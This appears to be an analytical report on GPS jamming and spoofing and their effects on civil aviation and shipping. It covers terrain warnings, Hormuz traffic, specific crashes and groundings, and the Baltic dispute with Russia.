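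Aircraft that do not recover from interference also create work for controllers far from its source. Over the North Atlantic, beyond the range of radar, controllers can place aircraft closer together if each can navigate accurately and report its position automatically. An aircraft that has lost either ability needs more space around it, and may have to take a longer route or fly lower, where it burns more fuel. One oceanic centre told OPSGROUP that the share of its traffic with GPS failures rose from 1% in January 2024 to 3% in June.

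### The spread of spoofing since August 2023

Airline crews had dealt with jamming for years, but widespread spoofing was new to them. CANSO dates the increase from August 2023. In the first wave, 80% of cases occurred in northern Iraq, between Baghdad and the edge of the country's airspace, close to Iran. Spoofing then became a daily problem in the eastern Mediterranean, in the Black Sea from March 2024, and along the India-Pakistan border from May 2024. Between 15 July and 15 August 2024, 5,655 flights were spoofed in the airspace around Cyprus, 3,228 in Israel's and 2,375 in Egypt's.

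Spoofing also began to affect aircraft near the ground. In *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Vulnerabilities*, a presentation for EASA, Bandieri (2024) marked an area where spoofing reached aircraft between the surface and 4,000 feet (1,200 m), and listed spoofing during arrivals and departures as a new type of event. By the horizon formula, a source 25 metres above the sea can reach an aircraft at 4,000 feet from at most about 165 km away, compared with 433 km for an airliner at cruise. Spoofing at low altitude therefore suggests a source fairly close to the airport.

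These developments led OPSGROUP to set up its workgroup, which spent six weeks on the problem and published its report in September 2024. The members judged the effect on flight safety "extremely significant" and ranked degraded terrain warning as their top concern. Of the 1,997 flight crew who answered their survey, 70% rated their concern as very high or extreme. Concern among pilots in general is probably lower, since those who had experienced spoofing had more reason to respond. The members found no case of anyone targeting a civilian aircraft.

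Spoofing aimed at ships can also affect aircraft. In August 2024, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea that Russian forces were using for spoofing. According to OPSGROUP, the spoofing was aimed at ships, but spoofing across the area fell significantly after the rig was destroyed.

Jamming was still more common than spoofing in the unnamed airspace that Berz described. Monitoring there detected 3,505 cases of jamming and 459 of spoofing in May 2026, so spoofing made up about 12% of the total. But spoofing has reached new regions. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* mentions reports of it from Caribbean airspace near Venezuela in late 2025.

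### What happens to the flights

CANSO published a detailed breakdown of consequences for one unnamed region beside a conflict zone. Controllers there filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024, based on what flight crews told them, and classed 799 of these as spoofing. One report can appear in several rows:

| Consequence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Controller had to help the aircraft navigate | 513 |
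| Aircraft left its cleared route sideways | 41 |
| Terrain warning | 32 |
| TCAS problem | 24 |
| Climb without clearance | 9 |
| Diversion | 6 |
| Go-around (abandoned landing) | 4 |
| Abandoned take-off | 3 |
| Aircraft closer together than the rules allow | 1 |

In about one report in five, the aircraft could not navigate without a controller's help. In fewer than one in 50, it deviated from its clearance. The only loss of separation happened at about 38,000 feet, when an aircraft climbed without warning. These shares are probably higher than the true risk per encounter, because crews are more likely to report an event that caused trouble.

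OPSGROUP has similar figures from an unnamed control centre, with 2,021 reports in the first seven months of 2024. OPSGROUP lists 36 terrain warnings in those seven months, while CANSO lists only 32 for the whole year, so either the figures come from different centres or someone reclassified the reports. Adding the two sets together would be a mistake.

Interference matters most when an aircraft is low and the crew is busy. Simon Innocent, a director at the avionics manufacturer Honeywell, told Aviation Week that EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, 25% of them (1,500) during approach. In CANSO's region, 48% of spoofing reports came from aircraft on the ground or at or below about 11,000 feet, which is consistent with the 25% figure because it also includes departures and taxiing. Both percentages may overstate the share of spoofing that happens at low altitude, because a crew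 that has just abandoned an approach has more reason to file a report than a crew at cruise.

Innocent also put actual occurrences at 50 times the number reported. Berz's figures imply a factor of between 12 and 38. Honeywell sells equipment to counter spoofing, so its estimates deserve some caution.

### The cost of false terrain warnings

In April 2024, an airliner was turning onto its final approach at 1,800 feet, in clear weather and with permission to land, when its terrain warning sounded. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without telling the controller, although the airport's published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above them, and they landed safely on the next attempt. CANSO, which recounts the case, considers such fast climbs the most serious effect of interference on air traffic control, and Berz calls them the most severe threat.

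The crew reacted to the terrain warning at once, as pilots train to do, but reacting to a false warning carries its own risks. The controller does not know where the climb will end, and the terrain warning may suppress TCAS while it lasts. At cruising height, where an aircraft has little thrust to spare, it can lose so much speed in a steep climb that it stalls. Some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed had fallen rapidly into the red band on the display. Passengers and cabin crew are often not wearing seat belts at that stage of the flight.

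The danger is greater still if crews stop reacting to terrain warnings. Over several decades, these warnings have helped make it rare for pilots to fly a working aircraft into the ground, but they work only if pilots trust them. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew hears 20 false warnings for every genuine one. The next warning then has about a 5% chance of being genuine, so pausing to check it seems reasonable. But if the ground really is ahead, the pause uses up the few seconds the warning was meant to provide.

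OPSGROUP reported that crews were already treating warnings with suspicion and reacting late. It relied on pilots' accounts of themselves and their colleagues and did not measure reaction times. But the concern is credible, because false warnings had become routine on some routes and sometimes continued until landing, with no way for the crew to silence them.

The workgroup advised teaching crews to distinguish the two parts of the system. Crews should obey every basic warning without delay, because spoofing does not affect the radio altimeter. Where the airline allows it, they can switch off the look-ahead part at cruise, when no terrain is near. This prevents most false alarms, but a crew that forgets to switch the look-ahead part on again will descend without it. Many pilots also wrongly believed that setting the navigation computer to ignore GPS would protect the terrain warning.

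### Iran, Tartu and Grozny

In September 2023, a spoofed aircraft nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base. OPSGROUP, a network of aviation professionals and not an accident investigator, published a picture of its track with a caption describing the aircraft as "almost entering" the Tehran region. OPSGROUP also says that spoofing has led other aircraft into neighbouring airspace without permission, but gives no dates or places.

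The risk that someone would fire on the aircraft is an inference, but a plausible one. Iranian forces mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard.

In late April 2024, two Finnair flights from Helsinki to Tartu, in eastern Estonia, turned back on consecutive days because interference prevented them from landing. Finnair, the source of this account, then suspended the route until the end of May. It explained that most airports have alternatives, but that the approaches in use at Tartu required a GPS signal. Flights resumed in June after the airport introduced an approach that did not need GPS. Both crews returned safely, so the harm consisted of two wasted flights and a month without the service. These events do not establish who was responsible for the interference.

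The crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 is much harder to classify. On 25 December 2024, the Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, when its crew reported that both GPS receivers had failed. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024* puts the crew's report at 04:25 UTC and a terrain warning at 04:37. Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau*, which also draws on the preliminary investigation report, puts the crew's report at 04:36:50. The terrain warning does not prove spoofing, because strong jamming can also cause false warnings, according to CANSO.

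According to FlightGlobal, the crew could not follow the area-navigation approach to Grozny and asked instead for one using a non-directional beacon, a simple and much less precise radio aid. They broke off the first attempt at 04:53, after the approach became unstable and they reported losing GPS again. At 05:11:42 they abandoned the second and decided to return to Baku. Azerbaijan's transport ministry gave a different account, saying that poor weather made a second approach impossible, according to Orda.kz's *Azerbaijan's Digital Development and Transport Ministry Comments on Crashed Embraer 190 Investigation*.

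At 05:13:31, less than two minutes after the decision to return, the cockpit recorder picked up the first of two explosions about 25 seconds apart, FlightGlobal reports, and the aircraft lost pressure in all three hydraulic systems. The pilots steered across the Caspian Sea by varying engine thrust, but crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 38 died.

The investigators established that objects from outside had pierced the aircraft. In their interim report, they described holes that iron-alloy fragments had made in a hydraulic pipe, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, and left the full analysis of causes to a final report. The state agency AZERTAC took the findings to mean that the aircraft had been shot down. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that a Russian missile had accidentally brought it down, and in April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani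 foreign ministries jointly attributed the crash to an unintentional air defence strike.

The claim that interference contributed to the deaths is an inference from timing. The loss of GPS had forced the crew onto a less precise procedure, and if the first approach had succeeded, the aircraft would have been on the ground about 20 minutes before the first explosion. But visibility was poor, and the approach might have failed even with GPS. One can say with confidence only that interference disrupted the approach and probably kept the aircraft in the air for longer, near air defences that were engaging drones. The jamming is therefore relevant to the 38 deaths, but they should not be counted as caused by it.

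In their preliminary report, the investigators advised airlines and authorities to assess the risks of flying to regions where GPS losses had occurred. TASS's *Kazakhstan advises assessing risks of flights* notes that they gave no reason. One good reason would be that a loss of GPS can be a sign of active air defences, a larger danger that an airline may miss if it treats the loss only as a navigation problem.

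### What has kept flights safe

Interference does not affect an airliner's engines or flight controls. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post on EASA's website, Franklin (2026) stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable, although the crew's workload and uncertainty can rise sharply. The pilots need another way to find their position and somewhere they can land without GPS.

Ground equipment can usually provide both. An instrument landing system guides aircraft to the runway by radio beams, and CANSO recommends keeping these systems at selected runways. En route, airliners can navigate by DME, and smaller aircraft without that capability can follow older radio beacons that give a bearing. Inertial navigation covers the gaps. OPSGROUP notes that inertial and radio navigation have historically been accurate enough for all en route airspace, including the oceans.

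Early preparation also matters, because a good position is easier to protect than to recover. OPSGROUP advises crews to begin about 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles (560 km) before the first expected spoofing. They should set the navigation computer to ignore GPS, turn off the hybrid inertial mode and set the clock to run on its own. In the spoofed area, they should compare the aircraft's instruments with radio beacons, a wristwatch and a handheld receiver, report the spoofing, and ask the controller to confirm their position if in doubt. Afterwards, they should wait for about ten minutes of normal readings before using GPS again, and avoid approaches that depend on it unless they are certain that everything is working.

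Controllers with radar can see a wrong turn that the crew have missed, and can give headings to fly until the crew recover their position. They can also assign departure and arrival routes that rely on ground beacons. Until recently, pilots and controllers had no standard wording for reporting interference or an emergency climb. In July, EASA (2026) updated its safety bulletin with phrases to use during interference.

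These protections have weaknesses, partly because some of them rely on GNSS. Certain radars use GNSS time to stamp their data, and most systems that locate aircraft by comparing when a signal reaches several ground stations use it to synchronise those stations. Interference can therefore degrade the controller's view of traffic when crews need help. A controller who is giving headings to several aircraft at once also has less attention for the rest.

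OPSGROUP found that a sizeable number of crews were resetting GPS receivers or terrain computers in flight by pulling circuit breakers, sometimes without official approval. This often worked, but manufacturers and authorities worry that a pilot may pull the wrong breaker, and on some aircraft the panel is out of reach. Few airlines had adequate simulator training for spoofing, and many pilots and controllers rarely practise navigation by ground beacons. FlightGlobal reports that a few days before the Kazakh investigators published their preliminary findings, Russia's own aviation regulator advised airlines to train crews for approaches without satellite navigation.

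Ground beacons are becoming scarcer because aviation authorities have spent years replacing them with satellite navigation. In some areas with spoofing, they may already be hundreds of miles apart. After a joint workshop with IATA, EASA concluded that aviation must keep a minimum network of beacons as a backup. CANSO points out that countries disagree about what "minimum" means. Some want only enough beacons to land every aircraft safely, while others want enough to keep traffic flowing normally. The smaller network would be adequate for a short outage. But EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future, and an airport that faces it every day needs the larger network.

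## What missing and false positions do to ships

A ship's crew usually has more time than an aircraft's to respond to a missing or false position. Far from land, a position that is wrong by several kilometres may do no harm for hours, and the crew can usually stop. The margin for error is much smaller near a coast or in a busy strait. At 15 knots a ship covers about 460 metres a minute, and a loaded supertanker needs kilometres to slow down.

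### From the receiver to the rest of the bridge

Officers on most large ships track their position on an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship at the position given by the GNSS receiver. The receiver also supplies data to the AIS transponder, the radar overlay and the autopilot, as Arora (2026) explains in *GNSS disruption at sea*, a guide from the marine insurer UK P&I.

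Even equipment that has passed the same approval tests reacts to jamming in different ways. According to The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, the displayed position may freeze, or the system may extrapolate it by dead reckoning, with a growing error. In live trials, the loss of GPS set off alarms on several bridge systems in rapid succession and briefly overwhelmed the crew. INTERTANKO, the tanker owners' association, warns in *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025) that officers who hear the alarm too often may mute it and carry on as normal.

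According to the European Space Agency, North Sea tests by Trinity House, the lighthouse authority for England and Wales, showed that ships could accept false positions from spoofing without any warning. A large ship usually carries a second electronic chart display (ECDIS) as a backup, but the false position can reach both, in which case comparing them won't reveal the error.

The effect on steering depends on how the crew has set the autopilot. In heading mode, it holds a compass course and needs no satellite position. In track mode, it follows the planned route, and a false position can take the ship off it. Suppose a ship is heading east and its reported position shifts 500 metres north of the real one. The autopilot steers south until the reported position is back on the route, so the chart shows the ship on its route when it is actually 500 metres south of it.

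Radar works without satellites, but much of the information on a ship's radar screen depends on them. The radar overlay draws echoes on the electronic chart around the ship's reported position. If that position is false, the echo of the coastline appears away from the charted coast. INTERTANKO considers this mismatch one of the best ways to discover interference if a recognisable coast or landmark is within radar range, though an officer might mistake it for a radar fault.

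GNSS also sets the ship's clocks and supplies the position in a distress call. The Royal Institute of Navigation (RIN), a British learned society, treated the effect on distress equipment as the most urgent part of the problem in its January 2026 report, *Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*. According to a summary by the trade news site Safety4Sea, the report covers emergency beacons, the AIS transmitters that survivors use, and the buttons that mark where someone has fallen overboard. International rules require much of this equipment, but the RIN does not expect it to work as designed under spoofing. A false position could send rescuers to the wrong place. Emergency beacons have some protection because rescue satellites can also locate them from their radio signals, but a man-overboard button that records a false position has no such backup.

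### What mariners told the Royal Institute of Navigation

The RIN surveyed 271 people, of whom 212 (about 79%) had experienced interference. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* gives the shares who reported effects on each system:

| System | Respondents reporting effects |
|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | 85% |
| AIS | 75% |
| ECDIS | 70% |
| Radar | 51% |
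| Distress and safety system (GMDSS) | 35% |
| Satellite communications | 33% |
| Voice and long-range radio | 29% |
| NAVTEX (broadcast safety warnings) | 15% |

Eleven percent had seen the wrong time on their distress equipment. Respondents also named the gyrocompass, speed log and voyage data recorder as affected.

The lower rows are surprising because a radio can carry a voice without position data. The RIN blames unnecessary connections between GNSS receivers and other electronics, and wants manufacturers to remove them. Among its respondents, 35% wanted to be able to isolate GNSS from the ship's other digital systems. Receivers needed a restart or manual adjustment to recover fully about 20% of the time, though nobody reported a permanently damaged receiver.

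These percentages show how many mariners had seen a system affected, not how often it fails. The respondents also don't represent shipping as a whole. About 61% worked on tankers, which often sail to the Gulf, and the survey probably overrepresents people who have met interference, as OPSGROUP's did. The stated margin of error of 6 percentage points would hold only for a random sample. The survey may also undercount spoofing, because 27% of respondents were not confident that their equipment could easily detect it.

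### Ships that see each other in the wrong place

A crew whose own position is correct may still be unable to trust the screen, because it also plots the false positions that other ships broadcast by AIS. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas describes the result as "just chaos on your electronic chart display". He thinks very few captains would take a supertanker through the strait, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, in these conditions.

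Suppose two tankers approach each other at night, and only one has a false position. The other tanker's radar shows an echo a few kilometres ahead, but the AIS symbol that should identify it appears at an inland airport. The officer knows that a ship is there but not which one, so cannot easily call it by name. Any collision warning that relies on the AIS position is useless. AIS symbols also appear on open water where there is no ship.

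Spoofing can also give many ships nearly the same position, so their symbols overlap. At the start of the Iran war in 2026, a dozen vessels, including tugs and offshore craft, appeared at and around Al Hamra airport in the United Arab Emirates. Hundreds of others seemed to be tracing circles at sea, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf*. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Humphreys said that neither the ships nor the spoofer was moving in circles. He suspects the pattern is a default in some cheap spoofing devices.

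Radar largely avoids the problem because it measures the distance and direction of another ship directly, without relying on either ship's GNSS receiver. INTERTANKO therefore tells officers not to use AIS for avoiding collisions. It adds that virtual navigation marks, which authorities broadcast by AIS at fixed coordinates, stay in the right place. However, officers will still misjudge how far away the marks are if their own ship's GNSS position is wrong.

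False positions also have commercial effects. An INTERTANKO presentation described a ship that had an uneventful passage from Mombasa to Kuwait. New charterers then rejected it because a tracking website wrongly showed a call at an Iranian port, which would have breached sanctions. Such mistakes are more likely because some sanctioned tankers falsify their own AIS positions, and a charterer who sees only the track may not be able to tell whether a ship did this or was affected by interference.

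### The Black Sea and the Baltic

Spoofing at sea first drew wide attention in June 2017. The master of a ship off Novorossiysk, on Russia's Black Sea coast, told the US Coast Guard that GPS had placed the ship at an inland airport, and at least 20 ships in the area had similar trouble. Two years later, 14 maritime associations asked the Coast Guard to seek action at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), citing a report on Russian interference in the Black Sea and Syria by C4ADS, an American research group (Spatial Source, *Maritime groups call for international resolution against GNSS disruption*, 2019). C4ADS had counted over 10,000 instances of spoofing in two years. The Georgia Tech study counted vessels, so the two counts can't be compared to show how fast the problem has grown.

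Roughly a third of the RIN's respondents reported daily interference in the Baltic, and another third reported none. Shipping Telegraph attributes the split to interference being more common in the east. The radio horizon would produce this pattern, because a source on the eastern shore can be out of range of ships on the Swedish side while still affecting airliners overhead.

An interference source at sea would not have this limitation. Researchers at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland monitored the southern Baltic from their campus for six months. In an article for Sea and Job, they report persistent jamming of several satellite systems and signs of mobile sources at sea. They have since put a sensor on a research vessel that sails towards the maritime boundary of Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave. Their measurements are better evidence of conditions at sea level than the aviation data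 used for most maps of Baltic interference.

### The Gulf

Interference in the Gulf has affected far more ships. Over 80% of the RIN's respondents who had been there had experienced interference with GNSS or AIS. More than half of the encounters lasted many hours or longer than a day.

The best-known daily counts come from Windward, which sells ship-tracking and risk services and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Middle East on the Precipice* gives an average of 972 affected ships a day over four days during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, with daily counts ranging from 693 to 1,155. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours, and more than 1,650 on 7 March.

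At the start of the new war, about as many ships were affected as on the worst day in June 2025. Windward calls all of this jamming, but much of it must have been spoofing, because a jammed receiver would not place a ship at an airport or a nuclear power plant. The counts also depend on which ships Windward includes. Its June 2025 figures leave out ships with only brief or small disturbances, and the Georgia Tech study shows how much such a choice can matter.

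Naval advisories support the general picture but not the exact numbers. In June 2025, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which a multinational naval force runs from Bahrain, noted "persistently high levels of electronic interference". UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British naval liaison office for merchant ships, said in August 2026 that crews' reports of interference were still below their March peak, but such reports are a poor guide to trends.

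Several parties are probably responsible. Ramsey Faragher, the RIN's director, told Lloyd's List that he thought Iran was trying to deny use of the strait while neighbouring countries had switched on their drone defences. The affected vessels include bulk carriers, tankers and container ships.

On 12 November 2026, JMIC (2026) rated the threat in the Strait of Hormuz as severe and reported that interference persisted there and had increased in the Gulf. Its latest update listed four new attacks on tankers, one of which caused multiple casualties. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (Harding, 2026) reported that up to 1,000 ships a day faced jamming. A week later, the marine insurer The Swedish Club warned shipowners against non-essential transits of the strait, according to *Swedish Club Urges Ships to Avoid Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026).

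### Why traffic through Hormuz fell

The Radionavigation Laboratory wrote in March 2026 that shipping in the strait had nearly stopped "in the face of increased GNSS interference". This gives interference too large a part. Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) named missile and drone strikes as the main reason, with eight attacks and several deaths by 6 March. A comparison over time supports that view:

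| Period | Interference | Danger to merchant ships | Traffic through Hormuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2025 | About 970 ships a day | War nearby, but no campaign against shipping | Down 20% in a week |
| Start of the 2026 war | Over 1,100 ships in 24 hours | Attacks on ships begin | Down by about a third within a day |
| Early August 2026 | Reports below the March peak | 16 projectile strikes in a month | Down by about 90% |

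If interference were the main cause, traffic should have fallen much further in June 2025 and recovered somewhat by August 2026. Even the 20% fall in 2025 was not due to interference alone, since Israel and Iran were firing missiles at each other and war-risk insurance for tankers had risen from $0.20 to $0.80 a barrel, adding about $1.2 million to the cost of a supertanker's voyage.

Ship traffic in 2026 followed the fighting more closely. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) shows that traffic recovered briefly, peaking between 24 and 26 June, a week after a peace agreement, and declined after the United States ended its ceasefire on 8 July. UKMTO concluded that physical threats were a greater concern than electronic disruption.

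UKMTO derived the 90% figure from AIS, which misses ships that cross with their transponders off. Crews have good reason to turn them off, since JMIC finds that Iranian forces put particular pressure on ships that broadcast. By November, JMIC could also use American data, which showed about 34 US-assisted transits a day. Other tracking data added between a few and about a dozen, bringing the total to roughly a third of the 2025 average of 138 a day. Part of the apparent recovery since August may therefore come from better counting.

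The threat of mines has also changed ships' routes. JMIC warns of attempted mining in and around the strait's traffic separation scheme, the pair of lanes that normally separates opposing traffic. None of the 39 transits that UKMTO tracked in the week to 7 August used those lanes. Ships took a northern route or a southern one through Omani waters. Interference makes these detours harder because a crew trying to stay clear of both a coast and a suspected minefield has less room for error.

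Faulty positions can stop ship traffic even without any attacks. Freight News' *UKMTO warns of AIS jamming in Red Sea region* reports that Qatar suspended all maritime navigation on 4 October 2025, citing problems with GPS. Two days later, Qatar allowed sailing again by day, when crews can navigate by sight, but small vessels had to stay within 12 nautical miles (22 km) of the shore and return before sunset.

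### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah on its way from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan. It was stuck for weeks and left Jeddah only in late June, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference*.

There is little doubt that interference was present. The day before, UKMTO had announced several corroborating reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea, with disruptions lasting hours, according to gCaptain. The ship's broadcast positions also matched another ship's in January, which indicates that they were false for part of the voyage.

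It is less certain that the false positions put the ship aground. Schuler (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership’s Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, reported Windward's view that spoofing was the likely cause. But tracking companies work largely from the ship's AIS broadcasts, which don't show what its officers saw or did. The voyage data recorder could show whether the autopilot was following a false track and whether anyone had checked the position by radar. Shipping Telegraph, in *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah*, could not verify the claim of jamming.

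The size of the errors also makes it harder to explain how spoofing could have caused the grounding. Windward put the average position jump in early 2025 at 6,300 km, and an officer who saw the ship's position jump to another continent would be unlikely to steer by it. If spoofing was the cause, either the shift was small enough to believe, or the ship went off course before the crew had worked out where it was.

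Published accounts differ on where the ship grounded. The claims specialist WK Webster placed it about 20 nautical miles northwest of Jeddah, while Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* placed it south of the port. The tracking company Pole Star Global found false AIS positions south of the real ones, which may explain the discrepancy.

### The Front Eagle and Adalynn collision

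Shortly after midnight on 17 June 2025, the tanker *Front Eagle*, carrying about two million barrels of Iraqi crude, collided with the tanker *Adalynn* in the Gulf of Oman. Both caught fire. The UAE's coast guard rescued all 24 of *Adalynn*'s crew.

In a preliminary finding the next day, the UAE's energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, according to the newspaper Aletihad. The ministry did not link the collision to interference, according to Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*. Frontline, which owns *Front Eagle*, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, DW reported.

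The case for linking interference to the *Front Eagle* collision rests on timing. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* describes sustained interference during the ship's passage from Iraq. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that interference was active in the area at the time of the collision, and that *Front Eagle* turned sharply right just before impact.

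None of this is strong evidence. Windward had mapped interference along the shipping lanes from Iraq and in the strait, so many other tankers on that route would have had the same trouble without hitting anything. Its count also reached 1,155 ships on the day of the collision. The sharp turn comes from AIS plots, which are a poor guide to a ship's movements when GNSS is unreliable.

The official finding, however, does not rule out interference. An officer can misjudge a situation because the screen is wrong, and "unrelated to the conflict" may mean only that nobody attacked the ship. The link to interference remains an allegation, and a weaker one than for *MSC Antonia*, whose own false track fits a known pattern of spoofing.

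The RIN's report nevertheless lists both accidents, and the December 2024 grounding of the *Meghna Princess*, as linked to interference. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) goes further, asserting that interference has "already caused or been a big factor in" groundings, collisions and fires. The published evidence on the two 2025 accidents does not support a claim that strong.

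### Finding a position without satellites

After the *MSC Antonia* grounding, JMIC advised ships in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz not to rely solely on electronic navigation systems and autopilots. Older ways of finding a ship's position still work well near a coast. With radar, an officer measures the distance to two or more recognisable points on land. Each distance puts the ship somewhere on a circle around that point, and the ship is where the circles cross. A compass bearing on a lighthouse or headland gives a straight line, and the ship is where two such lines cross. Accuracy falls with distance. At 10 nautical miles, a bearing that is wrong by one degree puts the line about 320 metres out.

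Depth is a useful check on a ship's position, though rarely enough to establish it. If the echo sounder shows 20 metres where the chart gives 60, the position is wrong. A matching depth is much weaker evidence that the position is right, especially over a flat seabed. Admiralty (2025), the UK Hydrographic Office's chart brand, recommends depth checks alongside manual fixes, the radar overlay and dead reckoning.

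Dead reckoning at sea uses the ship's speed through the water, so an unnoticed current of one knot makes the estimated position wrong by nearly two kilometres after an hour. That error is tolerable in the open ocean, but INTERTANKO tells crews never to rely on dead reckoning in coastal or confined waters.

INTERTANKO also sets out the order in which to act:

1. Try the second position sensor, since interference may not affect every receiver.
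2. If that fails, switch the ECDIS to dead reckoning and correct it with radar and visual fixes as soon as possible.
3. Put more people on the bridge and, if possible, move further from the shore.
4. If the position relative to nearby dangers is still unclear, stop the ship.

When the signal returns, the crew should compare it with a manual fix before trusting it, and check every clock that depends on it.

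These methods take time and practice, and INTERTANKO calls navigation without dependable GNSS a "critical, yet vanishing, skill". Harding says shipping companies have begun to retrain crews because of the disruption in Hormuz. In October 2026 Britain's maritime authority advised the whole sector to practise alternatives to GPS (Yachting Monthly, *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, 2026). A crewless ship would need other sensors and software to do the same work.

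The captain who chairs the RIN's maritime group argues that traditional navigation techniques cannot overcome interference while GNSS receivers are "baked in" to a ship's critical systems. She is right about the equipment. A competent crew near land can usually still find its own position, but plotting that position on a chart does not correct the one in the ship's AIS broadcast or distress call.

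## Whether the interference is accidental or deliberate, and what the law says

Operators intentionally switched on most of the transmitters that caused the interference described so far, but their intentions toward civilians in range are disputed. "Deliberate" can mean that an armed force transmitted on purpose, that it knew airliners would lose their positions, or that it wanted them to.

### Four explanations

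An air defence unit that jams GNSS to stop a drone may block a passing ferry's signal as a side effect. If its commanders receive complaints and carry on without trying to limit the damage, they are indifferent to a harm they know about. A government may also want to disrupt its neighbours' civil traffic to put pressure on them. Or there may be no interference at all, because a ship's crew have falsified their own AIS data to hide a voyage that breaches sanctions.

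| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Side effect of drone defence | Interference starts and stops with drone attacks, surrounds likely targets and also affects the defender's own population |
| Indifference | The state knows of the harm and could reduce it, but does not |
| Pressure on civilians | Interference continues without any drone threat, follows political events, or works on airliners and ships but not on drones |
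| Falsified AIS | One ship's track is false while its neighbours' tracks are normal, or a satellite image shows the ship elsewhere |

Falsified AIS is usually the easiest to recognise, because the crew changes only its own ship's track, while a counterfeit GNSS signal makes the reported positions of several ships jump at once. Recognising it is harder in places like the Gulf, where a crew caught with a false track can blame GNSS interference.

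Outsiders can fabricate AIS tracks too. In June 2021, AIS showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa.

The other explanations are harder to separate because the same transmitter can serve several purposes, and it affects an airliner the same way whatever the operator intends. The timing of the interference sometimes suggests the motive. C4ADS found that on 15 May 2018, the day President Putin visited the Kerch Bridge, 24 ships anchored near the bridge reported positions at an airport 65 km away. The operator was much more likely to be protecting the president than harassing the ships.

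### What six states reported from the Baltic

The Baltic is the best test of these explanations, because the affected states have published measurements and Russia has replied. In June 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden presented their evidence to the ICAO Council, the 36 states that govern the agency between assemblies. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces the main findings. From January to April 2025, interference affected 122,607 flights by 365 operators in the six states' airspace, and the monthly figure rose from 23,438 to 41,282. In April, interference affected 27.4% of flights, compared with about 7.5% in May 2024. In some regions the share was over 42%.

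The states identified these events from the quality ratings that aircraft broadcast through ADS-B, so their count measures detected interference, not harm. GPS World's headline, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, overstates the effect, since many crews will have carried on with inertial navigation and ground beacons. Some aircraft may also have arrived with receivers that had already picked up false data elsewhere. The states describe an Air India flight from New Delhi to Amsterdam that was spoofed near Rostov and Smolensk before it entered European airspace.

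The states located the sources by measuring the signals from several places. Each measurement gives a direction, and the source lies where the directions cross. They traced the signals to several jammers and spoofers in Kaliningrad, Pskov, St Petersburg and Smolensk. They also inferred that there was a spoofer in Rostov, in southern Russia, because 293 flights had broadcast false positions that circled the city. This evidence is weaker because a false position shows where the signal puts the aircraft, which may not be where the transmitter is. Ships off Gaza, for example, appeared at an airport in Jordan.

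In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, accepted that the source of the interference was in Russian territory. According to *ICAO Council calls on Russian Federation to cease GNSS signal interference*, from Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency, the ITU relied on the affected countries' own monitoring data, so its conclusion isn't independent confirmation. The purpose of the interference is still disputed, but Russia hasn't contested the location, and ITU minutes from March 2026 record an official's remark that nobody had disputed the source.

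### Russia's explanation and the case for intent

In July 2025 Russia explained the interference to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, a 12-member panel that considers complaints about interference. It said that for three years attackers had used satellite navigation to guide munitions to targets in Russia, including in regions that border Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. ITU's *Minutes of the 99th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) record that Russia called its use of the interfering equipment a "forced measure" to protect nuclear power stations and transport infrastructure. Russia said the interference could end only when the threats did, and that it was doing everything possible to spare civilian receivers.

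At an online meeting with Lithuania on 12 March 2026, Russian officials denied intending to disrupt services in neighbouring countries. They said that a separate authority decided how strong the signals were and how long they lasted, and that ministries would need three to six months to discuss improvements. The Tallinn, Helsinki, Vilnius and Riga regions were still on EASA's monthly list of 25 November 2026, though a ranking cannot show whether the interference had eased.

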